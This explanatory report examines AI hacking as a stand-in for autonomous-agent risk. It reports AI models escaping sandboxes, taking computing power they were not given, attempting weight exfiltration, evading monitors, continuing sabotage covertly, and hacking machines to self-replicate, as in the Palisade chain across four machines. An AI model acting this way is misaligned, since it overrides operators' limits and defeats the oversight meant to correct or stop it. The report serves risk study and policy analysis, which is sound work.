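# AI-enabled hacking as a proxy concern for autonomous agent risk

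## What does it mean to call AI hacking a proxy for autonomous agent risk?

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence to break into computer systems or to find the flaws that make a break-in possible. Between 2024 and 2026 it became a leading concern in policy on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. One explanation is that hacking serves in policy as a proxy, a visible and testable stand-in for the vaguer worry that AI agents will act outside human control.

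An AI agent might break into a company's network because a criminal told it to copy the customer records. It might also break in because an engineer gave it a hard problem and the answer was stored on the company's server. Both break-ins require the same skills: the agent has to find a flaw, use it to gain access, and work its way to the machine that holds the data. But the criminal intended the break-in, whereas the engineer only wanted the problem solved, and the agent chose to break in as a way to do that.

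An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, taking many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Its harness is the software that turns the model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to gain access or run commands. The criminal's case is misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system's help. The engineer's case is closer to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or operator's intent in a way they cannot promptly stop or reverse. It does not meet that definition if the engineer notices within minutes and shuts the agent down.

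Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, makes the same distinction between people who use AI to hack and AIs that hack on their own, "not even maliciously". He thinks the second kind of hacking could be the most destabilizing.

There is less agreement on where loss of control begins. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reserves the term for a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert what the system does. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower threshold, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The engineer's agent arguably meets that threshold already. Hacking belongs to the active kind of loss of control, in which a system's own actions undermine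 human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from the passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control.

If the engineer had run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems, the agent would have had to break out of it before breaking into the server. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that sandbox breakouts and break-ins have both happened, and distinguishes them from full escape and insider infiltration, which remain hypothetical. For an escape to outlast the original machine, the agent would have to self-replicate, which means setting up a working copy of itself, model and software included, on another computer. Most of that copy is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough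 hardware can run the model. If the model were open-weight, the agent would not have to steal the weights, because anyone can download them. Agents that run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them are a rogue deployment. If the engineer's problem was a test and the server held the answers, the break-in was also reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

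### Three claims inside one word

People who call AI hacking a proxy for autonomous agent risk may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The causal claim is that cyber rose on the policy agenda because governments and companies worried about autonomous agents. Documents from the time would support this claim if officials gave uncontrolled agents as their reason for a rule about hacking. Safety frameworks, in which developers publish the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one triggers, would also support it if a company had moved its concern about self-replication into its cyber category and said that it had done so. Documents that mention only criminals, spies and unpatched software would count against the claim, as would evidence that alarm about agents came after cyber had already risen.

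The dates of two sources lean against the claim that worry about runaway AI drove cyber up the agenda. In June 2025, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argued that AI risk advocates had paid "too little attention" to loss of control over military cyber agents. If the people most worried about runaway AI were neglecting cyber weapons then, their worry is less likely to be the cause. The Associated Press article *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) appeared in September 2026, five months after Anthropic had limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both sources are weak evidence, because the first concerns only military agents and a news agency may report a fear long after officials have begun to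 act on it.

The more modest shared-capability claim is that the same hacking skill is useful to both human attackers and uncontrolled agents, regardless of what anyone in government was thinking. If agents broke into systems without being told to, using the techniques criminals use, that would support the claim. The claim would be weaker if an uncontrolled agent could get what it needed without hacking, by renting servers or persuading people to help. It would also be weaker if the two uses required different skills. For example, a fraudster may need only a convincing email, while a runaway agent would have to operate unaided for days.

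In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) come close to stating outright that AI hacking is a proxy for autonomous agent risk. They list conducting cyber attacks among the capabilities that could undermine human control, along with autonomous planning, evading oversight, persuasion, acquiring money and computing power, and AI research. They also name Claude Mythos as a system to monitor in case it comes to power "fully cyber-autonomous agents". In discussing policy, however, they put cyber misuse and loss of control under separate headings with separate research priorities, and they judge current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control. Uuk and colleagues start from loss of control and observe that some properties that matter for it, including persuasion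 and autonomous replication, also matter for misuse, so money spent on testing them helps address both risks.

Hacking and autonomous agent risk overlapped before AI agents existed. A background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes the Morris Worm of 1988, a self-spreading program that compromised thousands of computers and went well beyond its creator's intentions, and NotPetya, malware that a state released in 2017, causing an estimated $10 billion of damage. People launched both programs, and neither involved machine learning. Like the worm, NotPetya probably spread further than its makers intended.

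The measurement claim is that tests of hacking skill indicate how dangerous an agent would be outside human control. Assessing it requires separating capability (what a model can do if it tries) from propensity (how often it tries). The claim would be stronger if models that score higher on hacking tests were also harder to contain when they had the chance to misbehave, and weaker if equally skilled models behaved very differently.

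Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, ran an experiment that bears on this. They scored 13 frontier models on 29 tasks and grouped the results into three factors: misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and evasion of monitoring (E). Cyber skill is one of three ingredients of C, with autonomy and with chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge. The overall loss-of-control score is a product:

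LoC = M × C × E

A superb hacker with almost no misaligned motive therefore scores close to zero. Huang and colleagues then put the models through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only when an agent both completed a harmful objective and got past an AI monitor. Across models, the score had a 0.84 correlation with the average failure rate. Capability alone did not explain the pattern. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to monitoring evasion. The 0.84 somewhat overstates how well the method works, since they built each simulated scenario by combining one aspect from each of the same three factors, and the correlation drops to 0.57 at the level of individual models and scenarios. The experiment is still evidence against using a hacking test alone to gauge autonomous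 agent risk. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies for eight properties that threat models connect with loss of control, and hacking skill is not one of the eight.

### Mythos as a control problem

The most direct call to treat hacking as an agent problem came on 29 April 2026 from two analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urged policymakers not to approach the model "solely through the lens of misuse". In their view, policymakers should consider both what a malicious user might ask of it and how a very capable model behaves when it has a hard goal, some freedom to act and "imperfectly enforced constraints".

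Their method came from the institute's February report, in which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed a technique that intelligence agencies use to spot coming threats. The report lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorized acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Its scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where controls have failed and corrective measures no longer work. Hacking falls mainly under unauthorized acquisition of resources and is not a separate warning sign. For example, an agent might search for passwords or raise its own permissions.

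Verma and Tkeshelashvili compared this list with the Mythos system card, Anthropic's published account of how it tested the model, and found considerable overlap. An early version escaped a restricted environment and then posted about the exploit on public websites. When testers asked a model to end one evaluation job, it shut down others as well. In about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, Mythos privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. When testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute placed Mythos partway through an act of sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors, and mostly did so covertly.

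The text itself shows several weaknesses in the argument. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic calls the final model "greatly improved", though not free of reckless and deceptive behaviour. The UK testers saw no sabotage when the model started afresh, so their striking figure is evidence of how Mythos continues a bad course of action, but little evidence of whether it would start one. Much of the remaining evidence concerns concealment and test awareness, which are worrying in any model and have no special connection to hacking. Verma and Tkeshelashvili also return to the threat from human attackers. They explain why covert sabotage matters by pointing to malicious actors who slip hidden instructions into what a model reads, and they are most disturbed by the prospect of unauthorized users getting hold of Mythos and setting off a loss of control.

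Their essay also advises policymakers on how they should see Mythos, which suggests that they were seeing it differently. That is evidence against the causal claim.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in August 2026, Carter Musheno, an intern there, treats danger and misalignment as separate properties. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned. If a model breaks rules while trying to help, it may be misaligned but harmless. Musheno argues that the two risks "can converge when an autonomous model performs significant pieces of a harmful workflow" for ends its operators did not intend. His example is the intrusion by OpenAI models into the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

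Musheno compares the danger to a ladder. Every would-be attacker starts with some rungs in place, such as money, expertise or access, and AI adds more until the harmful act comes within reach. In most fields a person still has to do the climbing, but at Hugging Face, he writes, the models covered "much of the cyber ladder autonomously". The ladder illustrates the shared-capability claim, since the same capabilities can serve a human attacker or an AI acting on its own.

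He also gives a reason for cyber's prominence that depends on neither fear. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, and training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, whereas a would-be bioweapon maker still needs materials and a laboratory. Models may therefore have become good at hacking sooner than at other dangerous things. The fastest-growing threat will draw attention whether people worry about criminals or runaway agents.

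*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, 2026) also includes sustained loss of control over rogue deployments among the possibilities to prepare for, but it puts human attackers first. A Just Security article on the same work, by the same authors, stresses the "powerful incentives" that states and other attackers have to build such agents. Both pieces, like the work of Verma, Tkeshelashvili and Musheno, address what hacking skill could do when different actors use it, which is a separate question from why governments took up cyber.

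### The case for ordinary misuse

The rival explanation is simpler. Cyber rose because people already attack with AI, and autonomy is a separate matter.

The best evidence for concern about people misusing agents is a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. According to Just Security, a Chinese state-sponsored group got around the safeguards on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used it against roughly thirty targets around the world and automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites the campaign when it calls offensive cyber operations by malicious actors the "chief current concern" in the deliberate misuse of agents. That December, as leaders from Anthropic and Google were about to testify before two congressional subcommittees, Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) carried a warning that models "may enable threat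 actors" despite strong safeguards. The industry's own procedures also start with misuse. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes threat modelling as working out how various threat actors might use frontier AI to cause harm.

Some proponents go further and count even the uninstructed break-ins as support for their view. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls talk of models going rogue "analytically unhelpful" because the models did what people had told them to do, which was to find complex paths through a computer system. It blames whoever switched off the safeguards or isolated the test environment badly. The experts in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) are similarly confident that familiar security practice and policy can largely control the risk. The point about human responsibility is fair, but poor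 isolation explains how an agent could enter a stranger's server during an exercise better than it explains why the agent went somewhere nobody meant it to go.

Timing is also a problem for the rival view. In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists gathered about fifty experts, who broadly agreed that attackers' adoption of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative", because phishing and stolen passwords still worked well enough. They also noted that models had circumvented safeguards only in controlled experiments, and the meeting's background paper classed models hacking to pursue their own goals as a speculative worst case. Any rise in cyber's standing before that autumn was therefore based mostly on forecasts, whether about people using AI to hack or about models hacking for their own ends.

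The November campaign changed that, though it raised concerns about both misuse and autonomous agents. It was misuse because people chose the targets and the purpose. But an agent carried out most of the steps with little supervision, an ability that worries people who fear uncontrolled agents. An official who read about the campaign and concluded that AI hacking needed rules could have been reacting to the spies, the agent, or both.

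## Why would an AI agent outside human control need to hack?

Suppose the engineer notices the break-in and tells the agent to stop, but it carries on. The engineer can still switch off the machine. To keep running for weeks against the engineer's wishes, the agent would need a way out of its environment, a copy of its weights, computers with suitable chips, money to pay for them, and a way to survive attempts to shut it down. Hacking could help with all of these, but an agent could get most of them in other ways, so how much it needs to hack depends on which model it runs on and where it starts.

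### From the sandbox to a rented server

To escape a well-built sandbox, an agent has to find a flaw in the software that confines it, as an early version of Claude Mythos did, or persuade a person with access to move files or run a program for it. Many agents face no barrier, because their operators have connected them to the internet to do their work. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about research by the non-profit METR, most people who use agents at technology companies let them act with the user's own permissions and without asking first.

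Internet access alone does not make an agent independent. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and the agent's tools send requests to it from wherever they run. The developer can stop the agent by closing the account it uses. To escape the developer's control, the agent needs weights it can run elsewhere.

Hacking would be hardest for a closed model to avoid when obtaining its own weights. 80,000 Hours reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had no publicly known protection of this kind. An agent at Anthropic would have to break through that control or deceive someone into approving its request. An agent that runs on an open-weight model would not need to do either, because anyone can download its weights.

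In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into deliberately vulnerable servers and install a working model there. In some runs the agent worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that the model was publicly available and downloaded it. This happened most often with Claude Opus 4.6, whose task was to install Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. So a closed model can set up a new agent without stealing weights. That agent would run on a different and usually weaker model, so Opus would not have copied itself.

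The chips that run a capable model are expensive to buy but fairly cheap to rent. Air and colleagues put the price of one Nvidia A100, which is enough for the smaller Qwen models, at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. The largest model they installed needs two newer chips, at $5 to $8 an hour. The harder part of renting is passing the identity checks that big cloud companies run on their customers. In RepliBench (Black et al., 2025), a set of tests for replication skills, agents could rent machines through a provider's interface but failed these checks. An agent might get around them by paying a person to open the account, or by using a smaller marketplace that takes cryptocurrency and has looser identity checks.

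The alternative is to take over someone else's computers, by breaking into them or stealing a customer's login. Only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable chips. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers that an agent can reach and exploit is probably the main bottleneck for self-replication outside the laboratory.

Renting also requires money, and agents have so far been poor at earning it honestly. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. In four attempts it made nothing. Anthropic got very different results when it had ten models attack smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, in a simulation. Together the models produced exploits for 207 contracts, just over half, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds.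 The contracts had been robbed in real life, some of them before the models' training data ended, so the models might have read about those thefts. On contracts robbed later, three models together still produced 19 exploits worth up to $4.6 million.

The conditions favoured the models, because each of those later contracts had a flaw that someone had already exploited, and nobody freezes the proceeds in a simulation. Even so, the two results suggest that an agent short of money would do better by stealing than by working. It might not need much money, since the $5,000 in the Opus test would rent a single A100 for three and a half to seven months.

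People would then try to shut the agent down. It could make this harder without hacking, by keeping copies with several providers in different countries, paying its bills and attracting no attention. Copies on hacked machines would add to the defenders' work, because the owners would not know they had anything to switch off. Air and colleagues stress that once an agent has spread, people have to find and disable every copy.

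*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that shutting down a dangerous future system that can find its own computers, copy itself and adapt to attempts to stop it "could prove extraordinarily difficult". It cites a RAND report that explores measures as drastic as shutting down the global internet, or setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics on the ground. The argument assumes the system already has these abilities, so it does not indicate how near such a system is. *The Closing Window* is less pessimistic about weights that have reached only a limited group, since the authorities might still be able to stop them spreading.

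An open-weight agent with a few thousand dollars and a person willing to open an account might never have to hack anything. A closed model that started in a locked-down sandbox would probably have to hack twice, once to get out and once to take its weights, unless it found people to help. After that, the more copies it tried to run, the more it would gain from stolen money and computers.

Biological weapons are different because they require the materials and laboratory work that Musheno mentions. An agent could pay people to do that work or deceive them into it, but any of them might make a mistake, become suspicious or call the police. An escaping agent also needs physical things, mainly chips and electricity, but other people have already installed those and rent them out over the internet. It could break out and run a copy of itself on another continent without anyone touching a machine.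 Hacking is therefore a more natural focus than biology for people who worry about agents acting alone.

### METR's rogue replication model

METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, turned these steps into a threat model. In July 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it proposed studying "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles in the outside world. As *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) points out, METR said explicitly that an agent could qualify without stealing its weights or escaping its developer's control. One component task was to write a new agent that ran on OpenAI's paid service.

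Hacking played a larger part in Anthropic's version of the idea, which covered whether a model could make meaningful progress towards exploiting security flaws, as well as accumulating resources, deceiving people and surviving without help. By early 2025, at least one leading company had therefore made hacking part of its definition of dangerous autonomy. This modestly supports the causal claim, since it shows that a company had connected the two concerns a year before Mythos.

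METR's rogue replication threat model, published in November 2024, concerns AI systems that can acquire the resources they need to operate independently of people, maintain those resources, and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues credit it with defining such agents as a distinct class of threat. The three abilities depend on one another. An agent that rents a server will lose it if it cannot pay next month's bill. Even with a steady income, it will lose the server if the provider notices something odd and closes the account.

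When METR wrote this, the threat was a long way off. By its own measurements, the best agents of June 2024 succeeded only half the time on software tasks that take a person about eleven minutes. The argument was about what might happen once agents became far more capable and were operating outside human control.

A year later METR used the threat model to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It treated rogue replication as one of two likely precursors to an AI takeover, the other being AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 42 minutes. Extending the trend as aggressively as it thought reasonable, METR projected 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it still considered too short for rogue replication. It expected agents to fail more often than not at jobs such as setting up a system that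 runs a language model and withstands hardware failures, which an agent would need to keep itself running on rented machines.

Another reason METR called rogue replication "very unlikely" over the following six months was that fraud-prevention teams and police would be actively looking for an agent in the wild, which would therefore need to be far more reliable than a benchmark requires. METR had seen agents that could solve hour-long coding problems make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It did not examine the model's alignment, so its assessment covered only what such agents could do if they tried. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the assessment before publication.

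The part of this reasoning that relied on task length soon became outdated. By the spring of 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the best models METR examined could complete almost all of its software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. The point about adversaries held up better. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents can finish projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, such as finding software flaws. They do significantly worse when a task calls for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. Agents are therefore more advanced at hacking, the skill that has most alarmed governments, than at these other skills a rogue agent would need.

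By then METR had also changed its focus. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, states that METR aimed to assess near-term loss-of-control risk across the whole industry and, separately, to study how well automated monitors catch misbehaviour. The first risk assessment dealt with agents that had not escaped.

### An agent that never leaves

An agent inside its developer's own systems already has most of what an escaped agent would lack, including model weights, chips and electricity. To create an internal rogue deployment, it would only have to start extra copies of itself, or divert existing ones to other work, without the people in charge noticing.

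*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025) illustrates the danger with agents that write malware to infiltrate a company's development systems, so that harmful capabilities grow out of control on the developer's own servers. Even in this case, a human could be responsible, since the paper lists rogue employees as well as misaligned agents as a source of harm.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before they act, and to private information about how the companies use and monitor agents. The report concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment,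 but that they could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation by the company or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR had a mundane motive in mind. Developers train agents to finish hard tasks but usually limit their computing power, so taking more can help an agent succeed. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to solve a problem using an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. Opus reasoned that the scoring checked only the answers, searched online for a free AI model and used that. It acquired computing power it was not supposed to use, but didn't hack anything. The video describes agents pursuing "their own goals", but its examples are mostly of agents cutting corners on jobs that people gave them.

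Some evidence about opportunity comes from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. Rein disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read Rein's notes, and current models have to work through hard problems in writing that a monitor can read. Rein estimated that a misaligned model would get away with individual actions but that the company would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

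As for means, an agent could take roughly as much computing power as its human user had, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from a user who was not looking closely. At Anthropic, Rein found that an unwatched setup might be large enough to run about one copy of a frontier model. Keeping it going would require a long series of steps without one serious mistake. If anyone investigated, the billing records, system logs and transcripts would all have to be consistent. Agents were bad at this. They disguised commands in ways that made them more conspicuous and gave incoherent explanations. When METR tested whether Anthropic's best internal models could tell 16 effective strategies for evading the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, the models scored close to chance.

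A small internal deployment needs little hacking in the usual sense, because an agent with an employee's permissions can start jobs with the employee's tools. Hacking would matter more if the agent tried to get something those permissions did not cover, such as the weights, or had to interfere with the monitors. The internal case fits poorly with the idea that agents are dangerous mainly because they can hack, since the danger here comes from access people have already given them.

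The companies had some influence over what METR could publish. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could redact or anonymise their own information. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It stands by those conclusions but expected them to become outdated quickly, as more robust rogue deployments became substantially more plausible within months.

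### Why survival and resources might matter to an agent

The usual explanation for why an agent would try to survive, as Air and colleagues summarise it, is that an agent with a long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, gathers resources and makes itself hard to switch off. This argument goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann made a similar case for modern AI in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022).

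An AI agent whose job is to cut a shipping company's fuel costs over the next year has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not cut costs afterwards. It also has a reason to seek more computing power, which would let it compare more routes. An agent with almost any other year-long goal would have the same reasons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook chapter, calls staying on and gathering resources instrumental subgoals and notes that they can arise on the way to doing anything, "right or wrong". The argument does not require a malicious agent. If it is correct, hacking would be useful to agents with many different goals, because it can bring in computers and money.

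The argument is weakest where it assumes that a model will do what would be useful to it. Staying on past March would help the shipping agent, but it may never consider doing so, or its training may have made it accept shutdown. Evidence from current models mostly supports this objection. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. They concede that today's systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate. METR found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete them, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

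Researchers can produce self-preserving behaviour on purpose. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, testers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, against 0.5 percent in the comparison condition. The experiment shows that a model can act to preserve itself under enough pressure, but the testers created that pressure. A person could produce the same behaviour in an open-weight model by telling it to keep running and spread, and the instrumental argument would then not be needed to explain it.

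The lack of spontaneous attempts is also less reassuring than it looks, because most agents have had little reason to avoid shutdown. An agent whose task ends this afternoon can use extra computing power now, which fits what METR saw, but it has little to gain from still running next month. Developers are training models to pursue longer goals, and the length of tasks agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. If Omohundro's argument applies to these systems, resistance to shutdown should become more common as tasks get longer, even outside tests designed to provoke it.

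## Can AI models copy themselves onto computers they have hacked?

AI models can copy themselves onto hacked computers in the laboratory if someone tells them to and the computers are easy to break into. An agent that spreads by hacking has to gain full control of another machine and then get a working model running there. Until 2026, researchers had tested these two steps only separately.

### Earlier tests

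Air and colleagues report that in 2025 Pan and colleagues gave agents direct access to the target machine, so the agents could copy themselves onto it without having to hack into it. An agent running Qwen2.5-32B with a simple harness succeeded 70 percent of the time.

RepliBench, also from 2025, covered more of the process but scored each part separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it running there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families. They judged that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded on many of the parts and were improving rapidly.

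The best-known RepliBench result is less alarming than it sounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 task families, but this figure counts a task as solved if any one of ten tries works. If the tries are independent, an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten corresponds to only about a 7 percent chance on each try. An escaped agent that fails on its first try to steal model weights may not get nine more.

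Models also struggled with steps that matter for spreading. According to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which developed RepliBench, models that could rent machines had trouble installing copies of themselves there and keeping their access. One of the harder RepliBench tasks requires an agent to set up copies of itself across a network, then tests whether a copy can do the same.

Results on the institute's replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent while Anthropic and OpenAI were removing replication from the capabilities that trigger their safeguards. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate. However, more than half of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 tried to replicate when they were under pressure to keep a job running and already had access to a cluster of computers.

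A 60 percent score on the component tasks is a poor guide to whether an agent can complete the whole process. If an agent had a 60 percent chance of success in each of RepliBench's four areas, and the chances were independent, it would succeed in all four about 13 percent of the time. UK AISI cautions that even success on every component would not guarantee replication from start to finish.

### The Palisade experiment

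In May 2026 the security research lab Palisade Research published the first test, to its knowledge, in which an agent had to both hack a computer and set up a working model on it in a single run. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 trials. In most of them, two isolated compartments on one server stood in for two computers. One held the agent, and the other a small website with a single security flaw. The researchers gave the agent the target and instructed it to take full control and set up a working model there. They did not tell it what the flaw was, and nobody helped it once the run had begun.

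The lab tested four Qwen models and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Qwen agents copied their own weights, along with the harness and the software that runs the model. The Claude and GPT agents could not access their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their scores therefore measure how well they can set up another developer's model on a hacked machine.

Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones. Four cover the break-in, in which the agent finds the website, obtains login details, logs in and confirms that it has full control. The other four cover the copying, in which the agent finds the model files on its own machine, moves them to the target, starts the model there and gets an answer from it. A run counted as a success once the copy answered, even if it could do nothing further.

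The table shows how many runs reached the most informative milestones. The last three columns exclude runs where the agent refused the task.

| Model | Refusals | Full control | Weights moved | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 43 | 37 of 37 | 32 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
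| GPT-5 | 3 of 50 | 45 of 47 | 20 of 47 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 of 127 | 77 of 85 | 22 of 85 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 34 of 36 | 29 of 36 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1 of 26 | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 of 31 | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 28 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

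Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6 to 81 percent took nine months. The samples are small, and an observed 33 percent in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent. But the difference between the two Claude models is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Excluding refusals makes sense when testing capability, but it raises some models' scores more than others'. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate drops from 33 to 15 percent, while Qwen3.6-27B's drops only to 27 percent. The open-weight models' refusals offer little protection. They were inconsistent, rewording the request could get around them, and anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing.

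Every agent in the experiment was told to replicate, so the results apply most directly to a person who launches a self-spreading agent on purpose. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* read the results this way, and were more concerned about criminals automating known techniques than about AI escaping human control. Air and colleagues discuss both dangers, and acknowledge that a runaway frontier model would face extra barriers, since it would also need its own weights and perhaps far more hardware than a small Qwen model does.

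### Full control without a copy

Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 produced 29 working copies, although it was no better at breaking in because the targets were easy enough for both models. Testing only the hacking would not have shown this difference.

The table also shows where the agents got stuck. Opus 4 usually failed to move the model files, which total about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 runs, but the installed model answered in only six of those. GPT-5 moved them 20 times but never got the model started. These are system administration problems, such as keeping a long transfer going and installing the right software, and have little to do with finding security flaws.

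Air and colleagues attribute most failures of this kind by the Qwen agents to transfers that timed out, or to agents that ran out of room to keep track of their work, "rather than capability limits". The distinction is doubtful, because an agent that loses track of its work halfway through a long installation would have the same trouble on a hacked server, where people would also be trying to remove it.

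They also point out that the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4, with both succeeding in 33 percent of runs. GPT-5.4 took full control in 94 percent of its runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 58 percent, but once in control, Qwen3.6-27B finished the job 57 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 35 percent. Qwen3.6-27B's higher finishing rate is partly due to the set-up. It had a much smaller model to copy, and it could pass the copying to a second agent that started afresh, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session. The equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a small open-weight model had caught up.

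The gap between hacking and copying matters when judging whether the same skill serves both human attackers and uncontrolled agents. A thief who wants customer records has nearly finished once the agent controls the machine, but an agent trying to outlast its shutdown must still copy itself there, which is harder. In mid-2025, the best models were almost perfect at hacking these easy targets but close to useless at copying themselves onto them, while Opus 4.6 was good at both by February 2026.

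### Four machines on three continents

Air and colleagues tested whether a model that had copied itself onto a hacked computer could go on to make further copies. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put websites with three different security flaws on the last three. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one set of instructions on the Canadian machine and then left it alone. It broke into the American machine, installed itself there, passed on the instructions and started the new copy, which did the same to the machine in Finland. The chain reached India after 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a step. The last copy worked, and the researchers ended the test there.

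This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. If each step worked a third of the time, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts. The lab's larger set of chain trials, with Qwen3.5-122B, gives a better idea of the odds. Again excluding refusals, the agent produced a working copy in 19 percent of runs at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. At the third step, it refused in 327 of 421 runs. Some of the decline may be due to the targets, which differed from step to step. In most of these trials, the researchers' software started each new step. When the agent had to launch its successor itself, it produced a working copy in two of 32 runs.

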